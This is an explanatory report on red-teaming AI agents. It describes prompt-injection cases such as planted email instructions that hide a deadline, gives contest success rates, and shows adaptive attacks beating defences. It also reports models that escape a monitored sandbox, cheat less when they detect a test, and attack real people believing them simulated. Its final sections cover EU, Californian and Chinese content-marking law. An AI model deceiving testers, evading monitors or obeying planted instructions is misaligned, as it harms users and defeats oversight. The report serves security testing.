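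The second comparison pooled the efforts of more than 500 people in a contest, so its result applies more to a large group than to any one tester. Together, the results suggest that programs are better at trying many variations of a known idea, and that a large enough group of people will include someone with a new idea. The company's eight-person team cannot count on having such a person, which is a reason to add an automated search to its plan.

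### What changes with agents

A judge can find the harm a chatbot does by reading what it writes, but an agent can do harm before it writes anything to the user, and its final answer may look entirely normal. In one test scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message in the inbox carries hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline because the summary, though tidy, omits that message.

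A judge that reads only the summary would pass this agent. Dziemian and colleagues therefore used an automatic check for whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model to judge whether the final answer revealed it. For the company's assistant, the equivalent check would compare the user's folder before and after each run and list every outbound connection. It is still worth recording what the user sees on screen, because an attack that the assistant reports does less damage than one it conceals.

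Testers also have to build the environment the agent acts in, with a fake inbox, fake web pages and fake customers, all isolated from real ones. This takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The top performer in Gray Swan's original arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's chief executive says the pool of people able and willing to do the work has since shrunk, although he thinks a student without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

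Long runs are also harder to test because the harm can come long after the attack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. If the company's assistant remembers things between sessions, a tester should plant text in one session, close it, and give the assistant an ordinary task in the next. Within a single long task, the planted text should appear early in some runs and late in others. Each of these runs takes longer than a chat, so the same budget covers fewer attempts, and a low number of successes may only mean that the team tried few attacks.

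### A public contest on agents

Dziemian and colleagues drew their scenarios from a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and several large developers. Its 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have since replaced both models. Agents that used tools such as email or shopping services were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

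These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. However, attackers in the contest saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real fraudster would have to guess both. Each attack had only one turn to work, so the results do not cover poisoned memory or slow persuasion.

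The attacks that beat the strongest model worked most widely. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. A company that collects attacks for later use should look for ones that beat a well-defended model, because a collection from weak models will make a better-defended one look safer than it is. One family of attacks, all submitted by a single participant, presented the whole situation as a simulation with its own controls. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

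An earlier, larger Gray Swan contest in spring 2025 drew nearly 2,000 participants, who made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a success rate of 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside material and 5.7% for attacks typed directly by the user. The 27.1% counts successes per user session, while the later contest's figures count them per attempt, so comparing them doesn't show that agents became much safer. The gap between the two rates in the earlier contest suggests that the company should spend more of its testing time on planted web pages than on hostile users.

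### Why a fix looks better than it is

Repeating the attack that prompted a fix shows only whether the fix stops that attack. Suppose the company adds a filter that scans web pages for planted instructions, and the tester's fake shop page, which used to work in 7 runs out of 20, now fails every time. The filter catches this page, but it may miss the next one a fraudster writes after the first stops working.

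Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much difference it makes to adapt attacks to each defence. They tested 12 published defences this way. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The automated methods followed the same loop of proposing, scoring and revising attacks.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
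|---|---|---|
| Careful prompting | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to ignore examples of planted instructions | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | A separate model scans for attacks | 71% for one filter, above 90% for three others |
| Hidden check (MELON) | Runs the task again with a different request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

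The two prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of the standard set of old attacks, and MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, had let through 2%. MetaSecAlign let through 96% of adapted attacks. The old attacks were poor evidence because the defence's designers could prepare for them, and new attacks differ from those examples. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary office notices, so a filter could block them only by also blocking a lot of innocent text.

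The figures are for a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They still recommend filters, which take few resources to run, for stopping careless attacks. A filter may well be enough to make a teenager with a free account give up, but a fraudster who stands to make money may keep trying.

Training the model on the red team's own findings can mislead in a similar way. *PIPETTE* (2026) compares two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same small model and 560 tasks. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, PISmith broke into 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection of attacks and tried three new kinds of attack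 on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the model trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

A difference of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to both attackers rewording the same few tricks. Each attacker had a built-in check for variety, but the checks measured wording, and RL-Hammer had passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' own system instead rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. After training on its attacks, models resisted nearly all off-the-shelf injections, though attackers that kept revising for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. A red team that reports thousands of successful attacks should therefore also report how many different techniques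 those attacks used.

### Retesting the assistant

A proper retest of the company's filter would include attempts to break it. The invented results below show how a fix can pass the obvious test and still be inadequate.

| Test after the fix | Result |
|---|---|
| The recorded attack, 20 fresh runs | 0 successes |
| All attacks recorded earlier in the exercise | 1 that an older fix had stopped works again |
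| 30 attacks that the engineers had never seen | 2 successes |
| New attacks by two testers who know how the filter works, in two days | 3 working pages |
| 200 ordinary requests | 9 blocked, up from 2 |

Holding back some attacks from the engineers takes no extra effort if the team plans for it at the start. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling the testers how the filter works, because real attackers learn a great deal about a defence over time. The ordinary requests matter because a fix can make a model safer but useless. Zorz notes that agents hardened by standard methods sometimes learn to abandon the task whenever the data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's work.

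These results would block the launch under the company's release rule, because known attacks still get a file out. The engineers could improve the filter and retest it, but the three new pages suggest that they would need to fix it again within days. Changing the product's design may work better, for example by making the assistant ask the user before it sends any file outside the folder, whatever it has read. Dziemian and colleagues also favour limits of this kind, which do not depend on recognising an attack. The new design needs its own hostile test, because a planted page might get the assistant to describe the request misleadingly, and users in a hurry tend to approve requests.

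Retesting continues after launch. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, stresses that security tests must keep changing because attackers keep tailoring their methods to particular defences. For a company with a licensed model, the major change that calls for a new exercise may be the developer's update to the model, even if the company's own code stays the same. The licence should therefore require advance notice of updates, with enough time to rerun the recorded attacks and write new ones.

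## What red-team results measure and what they can prove

One working attack proves that a weakness exists. If a planted web page makes the assistant send away a user's file, and a colleague can repeat the attack, the team doesn't need statistics to show the problem. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose the company redesigns the assistant to ask the user before sending any file outside the folder, and the red team's next 300 attempts all fail. How much that proves depends on what the team counted and how closely its tests resemble real use.

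### Defining the attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, under stated rules, that produce the unwanted result. The rules matter because the same records can yield several rates. Suppose the testers have 50 goals, such as getting the assistant to send out a tax return, and make 20 attempts at each. The judge counts 40 successes across 10 of the goals. In 200 of the 1,000 attempts, the test environment crashes before the assistant can finish.

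| What the team counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Attempts that ran to the end | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Goals reached at least once | 10 / 50 | 20% |

All three figures are correct, but the 20% would probably rise if the testers made more attempts at each goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates are usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed.

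Leaving out some attempts can change the rate even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, excluding the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Over all runs, the rate would be about 16%. The 45% is more useful for judging the risk from a model that is already trying to escape, and the 16% for judging how often the whole test ended in an undetected escape.

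An attack success rate can be meaningless if the test prompts are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another study had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten prompts about political activities and plainly allowed answering two, with the other seven borderline. The models in that study "failed" on 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, and some of those failures were helpful answers to harmless questions.

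### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often make the same kind of mistake as comparing three-year survival under an old medical treatment with two-year survival under a new one. For a fair comparison, they require that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that each rate measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A larger sample does not help if either condition fails.

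Their main example compares two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while a well-known rival, GCG, succeeded on 31%. GCG spends 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to a request, and Huang's team then generated a single reply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It used 49 settings with eight replies each, so every request had 392 chances to succeed.

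With those 392 chances, a method that worked on only about one reply in 178 could have scored 89%. If each reply succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of 392 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³⁹². Setting this equal to 0.89 gives a p of about 0.0056, or one in 178.

This assumes that all the requests are equally hard, so it shows only what is possible. To find out what happened, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 replies per request at every setting. The success rate on single replies stayed around 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate on the best of 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. Their criticism therefore holds up in this case. Much of the 89% came from the number of tries, and on single replies the method may be no better than GCG.

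The 89% still has some meaning, because a real attacker with an open model can easily generate 392 replies and needs only one that works. The mistake was comparing it with a rate for single replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produces as it runs.

They also tried the simplest attack, repeating the request. They sent each of the 160 prompts to Llama 2 unaltered 50 times, at a very random setting, and 83% of the prompts got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and the harmless prompts inflate both figures. Even so, a team that reports its best result out of 50 tries should show that its method beats sending the unaltered prompt 50 times.

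Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a few widely cited comparisons in detail, and add that definitions of the rate are often ambiguous and that the code for computing it is often missing. They do not count how many published comparisons fail, so "often" is their judgement, though a plausible one. In any case, a reader who cannot tell how a team computed its rate has no reason to trust the comparison.

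### Correcting for the judge

A judge's false positives can inflate a low success rate, as in the earlier example where 20 real successes became 65 reported ones. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. Suppose the true rate is again 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and flags 5% of harmless ones.

```
observed rate = caught × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)
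              = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98
              = 0.018 + 0.049
              = 0.067
```

The team would report 6.7%. Turning the formula round gives the correction:

```
true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (caught − false positive rate)
          = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)
          = 0.02
```

The correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. A measured rate of 6.7% corresponds to a true rate of 3.1% if the judge actually flags 4% of harmless replies, but only 0.8% if it flags 6%. The team would have to label about 1,800 harmless replies by hand to estimate a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point. When successes are rare, it is easier to reread everything the judge flagged. Of the 67 replies flagged in every 1,000, 18 turn out to be harmful. Dividing 18 by 0.90, the share of harmful replies the judge catches, gives 20 per 1,000,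 or 2%.

A team comparing two models needs to know the judge's error rates on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The expected measured failure rates are still 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first and flags more harmless replies from the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

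False positives distort results most when each goal gets many tries. If a judge has a 5% false positive rate and its mistakes are independent, then when it scores 100 harmless replies for the same goal, it will flag at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A model that gave only harmless replies could then appear to fail on nearly every goal.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose for now that the company's 300 attempts were independent and that the judge made no mistakes. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At any higher success rate, it would be lower. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%, which is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. This does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe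 beforehand.

Kaur (2026) extends this reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to examine which claims a clean result can support. The paper consists mainly of calculations, using harm rates that Kaur assumed rather than measured. The table applies these calculations to 520 attempts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts.

| True rate of harm | Chance that 520 attempts all look clean | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
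|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on an existing benchmark is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost worthless as evidence against rare ones. Kaur argues that for rare failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The line between common and rare depends on how many attempts a team can make. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000, which looks low now that automated attack loops can run thousands of attempts in an afternoon, although it is much harder to make 100,000 attempts that really differ from one another.

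Showing an improvement takes more attempts than setting an upper bound. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix halved a 1% failure rate, the company would need about 3,700 attempts before the fix and as many after it. Kaur calculated this chance for eight published test collections, and it ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. The collections at both ends are poor examples because one measures needless refusals and the other is a multiple-choice test. The chance was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, both well-known sets of attacks.

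Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. Kaur compares how likely a result is under two possible failure rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. A clean result in 520 attempts is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it strongly favours the lower rate. A single failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, as Kaur later acknowledges, but only by a factor of about seven, since a 1% rate would usually produce around five failures. The claim is correct, but a reproduced attack still proves that the assistant can fail in that way, and no number of other attempts can disprove it.

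### From one attempt to many

Even a low success rate per attempt adds up when an attacker keeps trying, as the contest figures showed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company's 300 failed attempts therefore don't rule out that a fraudster could probably break the assistant with 100 planted pages. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be under about 0.05%, and the red team would need about 5,800 attempts, all unsuccessful, to support that claim.

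Because persistence matters so much, the effort an attack takes can be a more useful measure than the share of attempts that work. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although every system tested remained vulnerable. This measure also gives the company a better idea of whether an attack would cost the fraudster more than it would bring in.

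### Where independence and random sampling fail

The 63% applies only if every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. An average of 1% could also come from 100 goals where attempts at one always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail. Someone who picks one of those goals at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding every time and a 99% chance of never succeeding. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases, and readers can see where if the red team reports the successes for each goal separately.

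Similar attempts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten rewordings of each of 30 planted pages. If one version of a page fails, the others are likely to fail too. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that putting the smaller number into the usual formula is only a rough guide, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies between groups. That model gives an upper bound of about 1.4%.

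Attempts that build on one another are even less independent. A tester who sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply has, in Kaur's terms, run one trial. A second trial would need a different tester, or at least a new session that carries nothing over from the first. Counting each message as a trial could turn three afternoons of testing into 300 trials and make the upper bound on the attack success rate far too low.

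Even one such campaign can be strong evidence if the testers are good enough. Kaur suggests measuring their ability with a positive control, a system that they ought to be able to break. The company could give its red team the old version of the assistant without saying which version it was. Suppose the team breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the new version, the odds that the version is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If the team breaks 85% of acceptable assistants instead of 10%, perhaps because it counts trivial faults, five failed campaigns in a row raise the odds by a factor of less than eight. These rates are invented, and the rate for acceptable assistants would be hard to measure in practice, but a company cannot learn much from a failed campaign if its red team has never broken a system.

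All of these calculations also assume that the attempts resemble what the assistant will face after release. The upper bound applies only to the kind of attack the team tried, so a harmful behaviour triggered only by something the team never thought of could be common in real use and still absent from the test. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Attack prompts ought to differ from ordinary questions, so this does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

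### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may state this in its answer or written reasoning, or the recognition may appear only in its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) also uses the term "evaluation invariance" to describe a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such a model could recognise every test without distorting the results.

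In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-release testing of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

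The figure does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may decide that the situation is real, or may behave well either way. But testers can no longer set aside the suspicious runs and rely on the rest. If the same share applied to the company's 300 failed attempts, only 12 would remain, which would give an upper bound of 22%. More attempts of the same kind would not help much. As Kaur notes, if a model adopts a single policy once it infers it is being tested, every further attempt measures that same policy.

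It is less clear how much the suspicion changes behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. The task offered the model a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very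 tentative, and tested only one wording of the line. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating rate about fivefold.

Recognising a test can also make a model less careful. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

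Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, had the same difficulty with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It saw so much awareness of being tested that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

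Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting a model would really work in. The company can similarly fill the test folder with years of untidy files instead of three documents named "secret". It can also run some attacks twice, with and without a line saying that this is a test, and report the difference. A small difference is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised the test without the line.

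Searching the assistant's written reasoning for mentions of a test will miss some cases where it is aware of being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have access to a model's internals for this reason. A company using a licensed model will rarely have such access, so it should ask the developer what it measured and whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

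### What a good report must state

Red teams already record most of what a reader needs, but developers rarely publish it in full. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how independent the trials were.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had generated five replies to each prompt, so anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 replies could have been that harmful. The count of prompts therefore doesn't show how often users would receive a harmful reply.

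For the company's 300 attempts, a report that avoids these problems might contain the following. The entries are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | A file leaves the user's folder without the user's informed consent |
| System | Full product, with build number, model version and filter settings |
| Testers | Four people with ordinary accounts who knew how the new confirmation step works; their brief is attached |
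| Goals | 30 planted pages, chosen by the fraud specialist before testing; not a random sample of real attacks |
| Attempts | Ten rewordings of each page, one fresh run each; six runs crashed and the team repeated them |
| Raw result | 0 of 300 attempts; 0 of 30 pages |
| Judge | Automatic log of outbound files; it caught all 40 transfers that the team staged as a check; two people also read what the user saw before each approval |
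| Upper bound | 1.0% per attempt if independent; about 1.4% if ρ = 0.1 |
| Positive control | The same testers got a file out of the old version in four of five separate campaigns |
| Test awareness | The assistant mentioned a possible test in 31 of 300 runs; nobody examined its internal activity |
| Other findings | One page made the assistant describe a file misleadingly, but the user still refused |
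| Not tested | Attacks spread over several sessions; languages other than English and Spanish |

The company should settle the definition of success, the goals and the number of attempts before testing starts, and keep a dated copy of the plan. Otherwise it could stop after a lucky run or quietly drop a page that worked. Kaur recommends publishing such a plan and wants independent bodies to hold collections of attacks that developers cannot see in advance.

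The report's main claim should be limited to what the table shows. The company could write that its testers tried 300 times to steal a file using planted web pages, that every attempt failed, and that the tests would probably have revealed a success rate above about 1.4% for attacks of this kind. To claim that "our assistant is secure against prompt injection," the company would need evidence about attacks that nobody has tried, and a customer who reads that claim should ask to see the table.

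## What must be marked and the ways of marking it

A company that builds an assistant on a licensed model usually has no legal duty to red team the assistant, but in the European Union it must mark what the assistant generates. Article 50 of the AI Act applies to providers of AI systems, and the company is the provider of its assistant even if another company trained the model. The company may rely on the model developer's marks, but under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, it remains responsible for showing that those marks comply.

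### The duty in the European Union

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make sure that others can detect it. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, it is whichever is lower.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. EU Regulation 2026/1744 gave providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. That transition period is over, and a newly launched assistant would not have qualified for it.

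The guidelines settle many questions about what counts as synthetic content. Applied to the assistant, they give roughly these answers.

| What the assistant produces | Must the company mark it? |
|---|---|
| A poem, or a summary of a long report | Yes, unless it is very short |
| A picture, or the user's photo with a person removed | Yes |
| An email that the agent writes to a customer | Yes, because a person will read it |
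| The user's letter with the spelling corrected | No, this is standard editing |
| A translation of the user's letter | No |
| The user's photo with the red-eye removed | No |
| A script that cleans a spreadsheet, including its comments | No, source code is out of scope |
| The agent's web requests and intermediate reasoning | No |

The exemption for translations is surprising, because the model generates every word of a translation. It also seems to open a gap, since a user could have one assistant write an article and another translate it, and the second assistant's provider would have no duty to mark the translation.

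Article 50(4) places separate duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. As the European Commission summarises it, they must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties also began on 2 August 2026, but with no transition period.

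A newspaper that illustrates a story with a fake photograph is a deployer and has to label it. A teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate for fun is probably not a deployer, and a fraudster will ignore the rule. Neither is likely to add a visible label, so any warning has to come from the marks the provider put in.

### The code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out specific measures for meeting the duty. As with the code for general-purpose models, signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that its own measures are adequate.

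Signatories must apply both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and text in a file format that can hold metadata. Text that a user can copy out of a chat window cannot hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The code acknowledges that watermarks in such text may be less reliable than in very long text.

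Signatories must also provide a detector free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. If the general public may see the content, they must have access to the detector. But for watermarks in free-form text, the provider may restrict access to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results could mislead other people. The provider must delete whatever people submit as soon as the check is done.

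At present, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector in turn. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary of the code by the law firm Freshfields, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could do this through a common interface that passes each query to the right detector, a publicly readable "signpost" in the content, a shared detector, or something equally effective.

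The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney, which both run popular image generators, are not on the list, but the law still applies to them in the EU.

Google signed the code of practice but objected to parts of the approach. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, argues that more regulatory complexity could harm Europe's competitiveness while the technology is still changing, and that a flood of overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. The objection about confusion has some force against visible labels, which people may stop noticing, but much less against the provider's duty, because nobody sees a machine-readable mark until they look for it. Google also has a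 commercial interest in how the market for marks develops, since its own watermark, SynthID, is already the basis of partnerships with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must offer a free detector, give users the option of a visible label, and include a hidden disclosure in every output. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, or link to a web page with that information. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data, whereas the EU code only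 encourages platforms not to do so.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text as well. Where content might mislead the public, the provider must add a visible or audible label, whereas the EU leaves this to deployers. The provider must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a number for the item. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms check for the metadata and tell viewers whether an item is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

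### Four ways to mark content

These laws draw on four methods, which fail in different ways.

| Method | Who can check it | After a screenshot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Anyone who looks | Usually still there | Easy to crop or paint out |
| Provenance metadata | Anyone with free software | Gone | Easy to lose by accident |
| Invisible watermark | Anyone with access to the detector | Often still there | A determined attacker may remove it |
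| Stored record of outputs | The provider | Can often still find a match | The provider has to keep data about what its users make |

A visible label is the only marking that alerts people who don't already suspect that content was generated or modified by AI. The EU has published three icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and one for use with an interactive second layer. User tests in several member states found the icons noticeably clearer when they included an explicit word such as "modified". Deployers may use an equivalent label instead, but viewers must be able to recognise it at once without clicking on anything. Audio-only content needs a spoken disclaimer.

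A provider can leave the output unchanged and keep a record of it. The record is either the output itself or a fingerprint, a short summary of how an item looks or sounds that stays nearly the same after resizing or compression. To check a picture, the provider computes its fingerprint and searches for a match. The risk of a false match grows with the number of stored records. If two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching and the provider has stored 100 million, a genuine photograph has a nearly 10% chance of matching at least one of them (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000).

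According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the code's first draft would have let providers rely on fingerprints or logs for text where other marks were unreliable. In the final code, these are optional and never sufficient on their own. Signatories who use them must let users control what is logged and how long it is kept. This helps privacy but also lets a fraudster turn the log off.

### How a C2PA record works

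The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The EU code does not name this standard, but the IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers it the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata.

Suppose a user asks the assistant for a picture of a lighthouse. The company's software makes a record using a hash, a short string computed from data that changes completely if even one byte of the data changes. It also uses a pair of keys. The company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In simplified form, the process is this:

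```
to sign:
    statements = "made by generative AI", name of the tool, actions taken
    file hash  = hash(every byte of the picture file, except the record)
    claim      = list of the hashes of the statements and of the file hash
    signature  = sign(claim, company's private key)
    get a time stamp for the signature from an independent service
    write statements, file hash, claim, signature and certificate into the file

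to check:
    find the record in the file; if there is none, report "no record"
    check the signature with the public key in the certificate
    check that a trusted authority issued the certificate
    check that the certificate was valid at the time stamped
    recompute the hashes of the statements and compare them with the claim
    recompute the file hash and compare it with the one in the record
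```

The certificate links the public key to the company's name, much as a website's certificate does. Certificates expire, so the time stamp lets someone checking in 2030 see that the company signed while its certificate was still valid.

The final comparison ties the record to this particular picture. If someone copies the lighthouse's record into a photograph of a riot, the file's hash won't match. This strictness also makes the record fragile, as the table shows.

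| What happens to the file | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Someone emails an exact copy | A valid record |
| An editing program that supports C2PA crops it | A new valid record that includes the old one |
| A program changes the pixels but leaves the record in place | A record that does not match the file |
| A program re-saves the picture and discards metadata it does not recognise | No record |
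| Someone takes a screenshot | No record |

A screenshot loses the record in a picture's metadata because the computer creates the new file only from the colours on the screen. Social media sites often remove the record too, without anyone intending it, because they compress pictures and discard the metadata when users upload them. A watermark can help if it contains an identifier that leads to a copy of the record on a server.

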